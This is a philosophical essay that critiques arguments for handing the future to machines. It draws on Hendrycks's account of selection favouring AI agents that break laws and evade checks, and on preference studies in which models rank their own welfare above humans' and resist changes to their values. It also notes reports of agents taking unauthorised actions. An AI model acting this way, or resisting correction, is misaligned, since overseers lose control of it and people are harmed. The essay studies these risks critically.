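Thomas Henry Huxley, a friend of Spencer's and Darwin's best-known defender, attacked this way of thinking in "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He pointed out that "fittest" only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Huxley thought that societies make moral progress by fighting the process that made us, much as a gardener pulls up weeds that would otherwise take over. De Waal thinks Huxley was wrong about how morality arose, but Huxley's point about the meaning of "fittest" doesn't depend on that.

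In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argues that "good" doesn't simply mean "more evolved". Someone can know exactly how evolved a piece of conduct is and still wonder whether it's good. If the two terms meant the same thing, that question would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried.

Moore's test doesn't prove as much as he hoped. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be. Being good might likewise turn out to be the same as being more evolved. But chemists needed evidence to show that water was H₂O, and this claim would need evidence too. The example of the lichens suggests that the claim is false.

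Moore also pointed out that Spencer believed life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. If so, being more evolved is at best a sign that a life is good, and we have to test that sign by checking whether more evolved creatures are happier. Faggella has the same problem, because if consciousness is what makes a future good, he has to show that the machines will be conscious, and knowing that they come later doesn't help.

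### The will of the universe

Sutton's stages also have nothing in common except that each comes later than the one before. Astronomers expect the last stars to burn out in something like 100 trillion years, and the cold, dark universe that follows won't be the best stage just because it comes last. Sutton ends his list with designed beings because he admires intelligence and understanding. Those are good things to admire, but the reasons to admire them don't depend on the history of dust and stars that came before.

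His phrase "the point of view of the universe" is better known from Henry Sidgwick, who used it to say that one individual's good is no more important than another's. So even someone who accepts that point of view has to count the good of the eight billion people whom machines might displace.

Verdon's argument from physics relies on England's idea about how matter behaves when something drives energy through it. Extending that idea to companies and civilisations is a big step. Even if the step is sound, using up energy faster isn't necessarily better. A fire uses up the energy in a library much faster than readers do, but that is no reason to burn the books. Thermodynamics describes which changes can happen by themselves, not how fast they ought to happen, so it gives us no reason to accelerate.

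If physics does favour a certain future, it needs no help from us. A government that bans a technology obeys the laws of thermodynamics as much as the engineers who develop it, so if the universe had a will, both would be carrying it out. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the soil. The doctor might be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that wouldn't justify refusing to treat her.

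Jezos and bayeslord also argue that if every species had feared evolutionary forks from itself, our intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged. That is true, but whether earlier species would have been wrong to fear them depends on whose standpoint we judge from, as with the apes who might have prevented us from evolving.

### What natural selection rewards

Someone might still trust evolution because it has produced so much that we value, but selection doesn't require the kinds it favors to be clever, happy or kind. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) takes three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Wherever all three hold, the kinds that spread faster become more common, whatever their other qualities.

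Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that lives in the livers of cattle and other grazing animals. To get into a cow, a fluke first infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Flukes that do this leave more offspring, which is enough for natural selection to favour the behaviour.

Parasites also show that evolution doesn't always lead to greater complexity, contrary to what Spencer's picture suggests. *Sacculina* is a barnacle whose larva swims freely and has limbs. Once a female gets inside a crab, she loses her limbs and grows into a mass of threads that feed on the crab and sterilise it. The crab then looks after the barnacle's eggs as if they were its own. Her distant ancestors had legs and a gut, but by the standard of selection their loss doesn't matter.

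Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection will act on AI systems as well. It doesn't require biology. Web browsers evolved, in his sense, as people copied the features of successful ones and abandoned the rest. His main worry is competition. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. He also expects companies to stop checking their agents' work after a few months without mistakes, because checking is expensive. Hendrycks predicts that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, by which he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind to the detriment of others, though, like the fluke, they needn't have selfish motives.

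A small advantage is enough. Suppose that one agent in ten is willing to break the law, and that in each generation companies copy these agents 10% more often than the law-abiding ones. (The numbers are made up.) After *n* generations, the ratio of lawbreakers to law-abiding agents is:

1.1ⁿ ÷ 9

Lawbreaking agents outnumber the others after 24 generations and make up about 93% of all agents after 50. This can happen even if no company wants it. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks expects AI generations to be very short, so the shift might happen quickly.

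People could prevent this by removing enough lawbreakers. If inspectors caught and removed a fifth of them in every generation, the ratio would fall by 12% each generation (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), and the lawbreakers would slowly disappear. Hendrycks proposes designing agents' motives carefully and building institutions that encourage cooperation, and he accepts that enough global coordination could stop natural selection from taking over.

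Hendrycks may be too pessimistic about customers. Most companies don't want an agent that lies to them, so selection could favour honest agents, as it favoured friendly dogs. He replies that an agent can also spread by only appearing useful. Which kind of agent selection favours depends on how well people can tell them apart, and that gets harder as agents become more capable than the people checking them.

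But even if Hendrycks is wrong, successionists who rely on evolution still need selection to produce machines that deserve to take over. Jezos and bayeslord, for example, say nobody has to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but feel nothing, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage. They give no evidence for this, and selection doesn't generally favor things that feel, since plants make up about four-fifths of the mass of all living things.

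Jezos and bayeslord cite the same theorem as Hendrycks, from the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. Roughly, the theorem is that the more the members of a population vary in fitness, the faster selection raises the population's average fitness. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that governments should leave markets alone to preserve variety, while Hendrycks concludes that a varied population of AI agents will adapt quickly, perhaps at our expense. Both sides can use the theorem because fitness, as Fisher used the term, only measures how well something spreads.

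Sutton could object that none of this applies to his designed beings, which "may not be replicated at all". Selection might still act on them, since later designs could resemble earlier ones without copying them, and some would still spread more than others. But if selection didn't act on them, the last four billion years, in which everything alive made copies of itself, would be a poor guide to what they will be like.

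### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton says his four steps seem "clear and sure to happen". Each step would have to be very likely for all four to be likely together. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%.

The first step is true today, but people can agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined, even though there was no world government. An agreement on AI would be harder to reach, because the chemicals had affordable substitutes and no country expected to win a war with them. But very few companies can build the most capable AI systems, so there would be fewer builders to monitor.

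The second step is probably true if people keep doing the research, and the third is a prediction about what they'll decide. People don't always do what they can. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human baby, and many countries have made it illegal. The fourth step also depends on people at first, because machines start with only the resources people give them. A machine that was already much more capable than everyone else might take resources without permission, which is a reason to be careful about the third step.

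Even if all four steps are true, the handover to machines that successionists want might not happen, because Sutton's conclusion also covers augmented humans, who might keep control in human hands.

The best argument that handing control to machines is inevitable is that the choice is collective, and no single company or government can make it for the rest. Each might prefer that they all stop, but none wants to be the only one that does. This is a serious problem, and we might fail to solve it. But people solve problems of this kind with treaties and inspections, which they won't attempt if they believe nothing can help.

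Some of the people who say AI will inevitably take control are in a position to make that happen. A developer at a large AI company told Teslo (2026) in *Handing over humanity* that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point", and that he couldn't see any future for humanity afterwards except under the rule of AI. He didn't want this outcome, though he was helping to bring it about. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 post in which Sam Altman gives humanity two options, leaving out the option of not building digital intelligence. We can be the "biological bootloader" for it and then fade away, or we can merge with it.

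A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Elon Musk, whom Page once called a speciesist for siding with humans, has used the metaphor too. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post of 5 October 2026 in which Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers thought he was endorsing our replacement, though a single sentence on social media is hard to interpret. Calling humans a bootloader assumes that our purpose is to hand over, which is the claim that needs proof. A bootloader has that purpose because an engineer wrote it to hand over, but nobody made humans for any purpose, so we don't fail at anything if we don't hand over.

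Sutton may be less sure of inevitability than he sounds. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 discussion between Sutton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Rifat's list of takeaways and points of agreement includes the view that technological progress can look inevitable, but history is full of unexpected setbacks, so individual decisions can matter.

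### If we couldn't stop it

Suppose all four steps are true and nothing we do will keep humans in control forever. Sutton thinks we should then be glad. In one sentence of the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development and says it should be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Even if machines will inevitably take over, it doesn't follow that this is good or that we should help. Everyone dies, and some people face death with courage, but we don't call death good just because it is inevitable, and we don't hurry it along. If nobody can prevent machines from taking over, nobody does wrong by failing to prevent it, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to help.

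We would also still have choices about when machines took over and which machines did. If it happened in fifty years instead of five, most of today's adults could live out their lives first. The choice of machines would matter even more. Sutton himself tells Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that we should try to make the future good.

Patel accepts all four steps of Sutton's argument, but objects that even if we choose to see AI systems as our offspring, as Sutton suggests, kinship isn't enough reason to hand them power. He points out that Nazis were human, and that we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Sutton replies that most people have little influence over what happens and that humanity's record is poor. He thinks the present situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change.

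Patel then asks what kind of change is being proposed, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. A Russian in 1900 who could see that the tsar was ruling badly would have been right to want something different, but should have asked what it was before supporting it. This seems to me the right reply to both forms of the argument, whether or not the newcomers are our children. Dissatisfaction with the present is a reason to look for something better, but it isn't evidence that machines would be better.

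Patel also compares AI to children. We don't plan our children's lives, he says, but we teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubts there are, but points out that parents bring up their children anyway.

Towards the end of the interview, Sutton says that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and calls this "a very important point". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because it isn't inevitable if people are free to refuse it.

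### A better argument, without evolution

Successionists have a much stronger case if they leave evolution out. Faggella's interview with Martin Rees, the former president of the Royal Society, is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". If that title is fair to Rees, his view depends on whether the successors are conscious.

A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post criticising successionism, defends the idea. The commenter argues that critics who won't say what makes a being or a future valuable seem to be saying that humans should stay in charge because they happen to be in charge, while critics who do say must admit that something else might have more of it. The commenter agrees that many versions of successionism are obviously bad and that we should think very carefully before doing anything irreversible, but doesn't think we can rule out every version now.

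The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Some things make a future good, such as happiness, understanding and kindness.
2. Some possible machines would have far more of these than humans ever could.
3. People could build such machines and know that they had succeeded.
4. If so, people should let those machines take over.

The first premise is hard to deny, although people will disagree about what belongs on the list. Critics can accept it and still escape the dilemma if they prefer humans as they prefer their own families, as Panickssery does. But this preference is a reply only to the fourth premise. If the second and third are true, a successionist can fairly ask how much happiness Panickssery's loyalty to humans justifies giving up.

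Each of the last three premises needs its own proof, and evolution can't supply any of them. The argument would be just as strong if we found that evolution usually leads to less intelligent creatures and that kind, happy, brilliant machines would be a fluke. It would be worthless if every trend since the Big Bang led to machines that feel nothing and care about nothing.

Moravec's version also depends on whether the machines carry on the patterns of actual people. If they did, as he hoped, those people might survive in them. The New Atlantis doubts this, because a machine that thought vastly faster, never forgot anything and had no body might have as little in common with the person it came from as an adult has with the baby she once was. It also warns that we judge the machines' world by what appeals to us, though what they consider good may be nothing like that. A distant ancestor with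 the mind of a lemur, for example, would be terrified in a modern city. The comparison could help Moravec, since the ancestor's terror doesn't make the city bad. But it also means that an appealing description of the machines' future is weak evidence of what it would be like. And the AI systems that companies build today aren't copies of anyone, so nobody survives in them even if Moravec is right about survival.

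### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

The evolutionary arguments seem weak, but some very clever people like them. Kulveit suggests that one reason is psychological strain among the people building AI. Most of them have heard that AI might kill everyone, and they are working to make it more powerful while wanting to think of themselves as good people. Others are sad at the thought that machines will make human achievements pointless, or want to be on the winning side.

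An idea that relieves this strain will tend to spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit thinks ideas evolve much as Hendrycks says software does. People combine old ideas in new ways and repeat the combinations that appeal to them. The ideas that spread best among AI developers will imply that the developers are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism implies all three. People can also easily assemble it from things they already believe, such as that humans have treated animals terribly, that prejudice is wrong and that technology usually makes life better.

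Kulveit thinks developers more often relieve the same strain without becoming successionists, by telling themselves that the risk is small or that it's better for responsible people to build advanced AI first. If he is right that the strain makes successionism appealing, it should be more popular among people who build AI than among equally well-informed people who don't. A survey could test this fairly easily, but he doesn't offer one, so his explanation is a plausible guess for now.

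Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he says he is explaining why it spreads, not judging whether it's true. The origin of a belief can't show that it's false. A student who learned her multiplication tables out of fear of her teacher still knows that seven eights are fifty-six. But Kulveit's account should affect how much weight we give people at AI companies who say that machines ought to replace us. If they would be drawn to that belief even if it were false, their belief is little evidence for it, and we have to look at their reasons.

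The same goes for their opponents. One commenter objected that you could write almost the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, and that it's bad form to psychoanalyse people before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of pessimism about AI, and had some notes for an essay on it. Nearly every human also has a motive for believing that humans should stay in charge.

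## Would a future run by machines be better than a human one?

A successionist who doesn't appeal to evolution has to show that machines could live much better lives than humans, and that people could build such machines and know they had succeeded. Perhaps the most careful attempt is Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller, who later helped build the Digital Consciousness Model, claims that machines could be happier than humans, and that people who care about future generations should therefore let machines take our place. Unlike the ranking argument, his case doesn't depend on machines being cleverer than humans.

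### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller takes two things for granted. The first is that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. These minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. The second is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not these made them happy. As a result we age, want things we can't have, treat each other cruelly and look down on outsiders. Shiller doesn't think an intelligent being has to be like this.

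He adds a moral principle, the Future Beneficence Principle, that if we could make future generations much better off without giving up very much ourselves, we ought to do it, even if this changes who those future beings are. The last part matters because replacing humans with machines wouldn't improve any future human's life, but would mean that happier beings existed instead.

Shiller defends this by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves in ways that harm future generations far more than they help us. Suppose we keep burning coal because it's cheap. Over a century this changes where people live and whom they meet, and so who is born. The people who suffer from the heat can't complain that we made them worse off, since they wouldn't exist if we had stopped. Hardly anyone thinks this excuses us. Shiller concludes that we should care how well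 off future beings are, whoever they turn out to be, and that this gives us a reason to choose a very good future as well as to avoid a bad one.

Shiller is suspicious of the objection that harming people is worse than failing to help them. The distinction is also hard to apply here, because if every choice leads to different people, no choice leaves any particular person better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. He also points out that most large policies will have both good and bad effects in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if only the bad effects counted.

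The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human lives fall far short of the best lives possible.
2. Well-designed artificial creatures could come much closer.
3. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if they went to these creatures.
4. Humanity could die out gradually, at little cost to anyone alive.
5. Therefore, once people can make such creatures, they should let humanity die out and leave its resources to them.

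Shiller imagines people having artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation being much smaller than the last. His argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on people who don't want it. He doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide, and he doesn't want anyone to stop people from having natural children. He leaves open whether humanity has a duty to replace itself, and says only that doing so would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

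These limits make the proposal less frightening but hard to carry out. If nine people in ten agreed to have no natural children and the rest kept having three or four each, humanity would shrink for a while, then grow again. So replacement would happen only if nearly everyone agreed to it, or if someone broke Shiller's rules.

The fourth step is also doubtful. If Samuel Scheffler is right, people who knew that humanity was about to end would lose interest in much of what they do, which would be a serious harm even if nobody died early. Shiller expects that the last humans needn't feel lonely or despairing, because their artificial offspring would keep them company. That might comfort people who already saw machines as their children, but the harm to everyone else could be too great for the Future Beneficence Principle, which applies only when the harm is small.

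The principle also seems to call for more than one replacement. If the first artificial creatures learned to build happier ones, they should make way in turn, and so should their successors. Shiller could accept this, or he could say that lives would eventually become so good that another replacement wasn't worth the trouble.

### Three objections and Shiller's replies

Shiller first considers the objection that imperfection makes our lives better, because there would be nothing difficult left to achieve if everyone were healthy and wise and got whatever they wanted. He replies that people could give artificial creatures weaknesses too, such as a limited lifespan or even a gambling problem. It would be an amazing coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate financial stability. This reply works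 if his first assumption is true.

He next asks why we shouldn't improve humans instead of replacing them. He answers that our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair, and that our characters come from a very complicated mixture of genes and environment. He adds that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

The point about food and space is fair, but Shiller thinks we understand human psychology too poorly to remove our vices, while assuming we'll understand artificial minds well enough to keep the same vices out of them. Doctors and teachers have had billions of humans to learn from, whereas nobody has yet made an artificial creature of the kind he describes.

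The third objection he considers is that humans make the world more diverse, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that designers could make artificial creatures far more varied than humans, whose bodies and concerns are all much the same. People have also destroyed a great deal of natural diversity. If we still wanted humans around, he says, we could keep a token number in small communities. Those humans would be in much the same position as the chimpanzees of Gombe, because others would decide how much space they had.

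Shiller admits that some readers will find his conclusion so unacceptable that they reject one of his assumptions. He suggests they could argue that people can't make artificial minds, or could never know they had made them; that humans have something valuable that nothing else could replace; or that we don't owe future generations very much. He doesn't suggest questioning his second assumption, that we could leave out our vices, although it may be the easiest to doubt.

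### Would replacement count as extinction?

Philosophers disagree with Shiller for different reasons. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) divides views on human extinction into three kinds, using a distinction between going extinct and being extinct, much like that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. Philosophers disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad, or might even be good.

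On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose not to have children. Torres holds a qualified version of this view. On a further-loss view, the absence of humans is also bad, because of everything the world would then lack. Henry Sidgwick held such a view, and thought universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humans no longer existed, though most of them firmly reject killing anyone to bring this about.

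Torres applies the three views to a superintelligence that causes our extinction. The views can also be applied to the gentler case Shiller imagines, in which people freely stop having children and machines take their place.

| View | Is it bad that humans are gone? | Does it matter what the machines are like? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | No, if nobody suffered or died early. | Not for judging the extinction. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who holds such a view, would also see no duty to create machines just because they would be happy. |
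| Further loss | Yes, unless the machines supply what the world would otherwise lose. | Very much. Happy machines could replace lost happiness, and curious ones could finish our science. They couldn't replace human families. |
| Pro-extinctionist, because life contains suffering | No. | Yes. David Benatar thinks it is wrong to create anyone who will suffer, and his argument would seem to cover conscious machines. |
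| Pro-extinctionist, for the sake of nature | No. | Yes. Machines that covered the earth in data centres would be no improvement. |

Shiller is a pro-extinctionist in that he thinks humans should die out, but he reasons like someone with a further-loss view. He wants the future to contain as much well-being as possible and would presumably be horrified if humanity died out and nothing happy replaced it. An equivalence theorist wouldn't object to what Shiller's volunteers did, but might see no reason to join them.

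As Torres points out, people who promise to prevent human extinction may also mean different things by "human". Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By these definitions, machines could replace every member of our species without causing human extinction. A successionist and Nina Panickssery could therefore sign the same pledge to save humanity, even though only Panickssery would be promising to save people like her children.

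### Could people leave out the vices?

Shiller's second assumption would be safe if intelligent machines were bound to be good. Bostrom disputes this with what he named, in 2012, the orthogonality thesis. It is roughly the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In the standard example, a superintelligent machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It fully understands poetry and human suffering but has no reason to care about them unless they affect the supply of paperclips.

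The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a paperclip maximiser is likely. It even supports Shiller's case a little, because it means that a very intelligent machine could also be kind. But if kindness doesn't come with intelligence, people will have to design machines to be kind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the pebble-sorters, thinks this would be extremely difficult because value is fragile. In a 2009 essay he imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't get bored. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might want everything humans want but not care whether anyone is conscious of it. Yudkowsky has compared human values to a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

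If that is right, designers can't start with a decent mind and leave out the bad parts, as Shiller imagines. A machine has no decent parts to begin with, so they would have to add each one, and forgetting one might ruin everything. They would also have to agree on which parts are bad. Shiller wants artificial creatures to be loyal but also free of bias based on group membership, yet being loyal to a friend involves favoring that friend over other people.

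Yudkowsky's claim may be too strong. Humans differ a lot in what they care about, and most of us don't think the future will be worthless if our great-grandchildren have different tastes. His examples are frightening because in them a single mind pursues a single goal with unlimited power. In a world of many minds with somewhat different values, one that never got bored might be strange but harmless. But the danger then depends on how much power any one mind has, and successionists want to give machines a great deal of it.

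Developers also don't have to write down human values one at a time, because they train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people getting bored, falling in love and arguing about fairness. The researcher at the Worthy Successor symposium who expected the human spirit to live on in AI was relying on this. But human writing also contains our vices, and a machine could learn from it what people value without coming to care about the same things.

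Other people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out for itself what is right, as Sidgwick expected of a superior bee. The machine would still have to care about the answer. If understanding improves morals, more capable AI systems should already show somewhat better values than less capable ones, and researchers have started to measure whether they do.

### Measuring what AI systems prefer

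Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

They then tried to fit the answers with a single scale. Each outcome *x* gets an average score μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is:

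Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If the difference equals the number it is divided by, the chance is about 84%.

The scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers sampled.

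Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how a model's score for saving lives rose with the number saved, then calculated which numbers it valued equally. By this measure, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, with some exceptions, which supports the hope that understanding brings better morals. But they were also less willing to have their values changed later. This reluctance would be admirable in a machine with excellent values but dangerous if its designers had made a mistake. The more capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because developers train them on much of the same text. If so,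 models do get some of their preferences from human culture, though not obviously ones people would be proud of.

Later researchers have questioned whether these choices show what a model values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. A four-point scale, which made the model favour one country or the other, produced a ranking of countries much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a neutral fifth point in the middle, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so every country scored the same.

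A neutral answer can hide a preference. An aunt might say she has no favourite among her nephews, yet pick the same one whenever you forced her to choose. That wouldn't mean she would let ten of the others die to save him. GPT-4o may likewise have had a slight leaning that the forced choices exaggerated. The original question was also about which state of the world the model would prefer, which isn't quite the same as which people it would rescue.

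Models' preferences also depend somewhat on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models a shorter list of 50 outcomes, either with no setting or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average similarity of 0.96 between rankings from different settings, where 1 means identical. But about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison between settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about two and a half times the lowest.

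Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five, gave the most worrying example. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings. A successor would be hard to trust if its respect for human life depended on the task it was doing.

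Even consistent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict about 94% of their remaining choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

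| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| A prize the model had ranked highly against one it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The models did better work when someone urged them to, but not when the prize was an outcome they had said they preferred. If a person said she cared deeply about saving tigers but worked no harder to save them than to save wasps, you would wonder what she meant. The models did do worse work when the prize was harmful, so they weren't entirely indifferent to consequences. Developers have probably trained them to avoid helping with harmful causes.

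*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reports a test of whether ten leading models avoided harming animals when acting as agents for customers who hadn't mentioned animal welfare. None beat the 65% that random choices would have scored, and nine did significantly worse. They did much better when their instructions described the company they worked for as ethical. The models seem to have learned from us the same bad treatment of animals that successionists often point out in humans.

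A machine successor that cared about people might try to give them what they want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge what a particular person would prefer among options such as flights, hotels and apartments. Each model's judgements were inconsistent with any single set of preferences. This suggests that the models would be unreliable at making decisions on people's behalf, though it doesn't show what the models themselves value.

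Developers have also reported AI agents breaking rules and taking serious actions that nobody had authorised. Future machines may be far better than any of these. But Shiller's argument depends on people being able to choose a machine's character and know that they have succeeded, and researchers currently disagree about whether a model has lasting values at all.

### Unaligned, but worth having?

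The future might still be good if people lost control of a machine's aims. In a 2018 post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what its makers want, would be a good successor. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay on the post, describes the possibility that such an AI is valuable "by its own and even by our lights".

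Christiano was replying to people who would be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do. He thinks they picture AI as a child, and that picturing it as a company would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through the universe maximising profit even after everyone had forgotten what the profit was for. He argues that such comparisons can't tell us whether a future run by machines would be better, and he doesn't claim that either one is right.

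He also distinguishes being a good successor from being a moral patient. A sadist can suffer, so it would be wrong to torture him, but nobody should give him control of the future. Similarly, a machine could deserve kind treatment even if it shouldn't replace us.

Christiano takes the question seriously because an unaligned machine with good values might be easier to build than an obedient one, and could then serve as a last resort. One of his suggestions is to simulate the evolution of a civilisation and hand control to its members if they would do the same for a civilisation like ours. This would at least select for generosity, but the simulation might involve as much suffering as our own evolution did, and the members might behave well only because they suspected they were being tested.

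Matthew Barnett is more optimistic. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that people expect little from unaligned AI because they picture the paperclip maximiser, and he cites his own Twitter poll as evidence. He thinks unaligned machines might well be conscious, perhaps even more so than humans. He also points out that most humans want nice houses and success for their children, and aren't trying to fill the universe with happiness. So if you care only about total well-being, it's unclear whether a future that follows human wishes would be better than one that follows the machines' wishes.

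Barnett doesn't think this makes alignment pointless. People alive today would clearly do better if machines shared their preferences, and so would anyone who wants our species to survive. His argument should trouble only strict utilitarians. Even they could reply that a few people devote themselves to the good of others and that many more might if they were rich and had centuries to think, while nobody knows how many machines would.

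In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if tiny differences in values can ruin the future, as Yudkowsky thinks, then other humans are dangerous too. Your neighbour's values differ from yours, and if she had the power to rebuild the galaxy, she might leave out something you consider essential. Either value is less fragile than Yudkowsky believes, or no human or machine should have that much power.

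Carlsmith also worries that fear will make people treat AI systems badly. He would like us to treat them gently, as possible fellow creatures, but he uses the story of Timothy Treadwell to warn that they may not be gentle in return. Treadwell loved grizzly bears and lived among them in Alaska for thirteen summers. He was right that they are wonderful animals, but they didn't share his feelings, and in 2003 one killed and ate him.

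### Alexander's list

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander offers a more practical way to judge a successor, by comparing two imagined futures. In the first, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. They have political quarrels, monuments to great robots of the past, and art, though we might not understand it. In the second, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and destroys all record of us to use the atoms. Alexander could accept the first future, and he thinks the most likely one lies between the two.

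He would want a successor to have several things:

- **Consciousness.** Without it, the loss might be total. It might come with any intelligence capable of defeating us, or it might belong to only a few kinds of mind.
- **Individuals.** He would be happier with many distinct machines than with one. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation.
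- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** A paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better paperclips. It would have no use for music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

Some people expect to avoid the choice by merging with machines, but Alexander doubts it. Humans have never merged with their swords or cars, even though surgery could probably have made it possible. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

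The list seems sensible, but it reflects what a thoughtful human would miss. A single conscious mind the size of a planet might have a wonderful life without friends. A better reason to want separate individuals is that if one mind runs everything, nobody else can point out its mistakes. Curiosity is also less reassuring than it sounds, because scientists have done terrible things to animals out of curiosity, and a curious machine might do the same to us.

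Alexander would hesitate even if a successor had everything on the list. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Larry Page would want humans to win. He thinks beings willing to kill for our land aren't as superior as they suppose. He would be most willing to accept machines that didn't replace us by force, and he doesn't expect machines he would trust with the future to appear by default.

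### Multiplying the chances

A rough sum can show how much depends on each of these doubts. Let *c* be the chance that the machines are conscious and *a* the chance that, if they are, their aims are worth serving. Let *g* be how many times better than a human future theirs would be if both were true. Count a human future as 1 and every other machine future as 0. The expected value of handing over is then:

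*c* × *a* × *g*

All the inputs below are invented. The evidence on AI consciousness is too weak to give a reliable value for *c*, and nobody has a good way to estimate the other two.

| Who is judging | Conscious | Good aims, if conscious | Gain if both | Expected value | Better than a human future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sceptic | 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.1 | No |
| Someone in the middle | 30% | 20% | 10 | 0.6 | No |
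| The same person, expecting a larger gain | 30% | 20% | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| An optimist | 80% | 70% | 10 | 5.6 | Yes |
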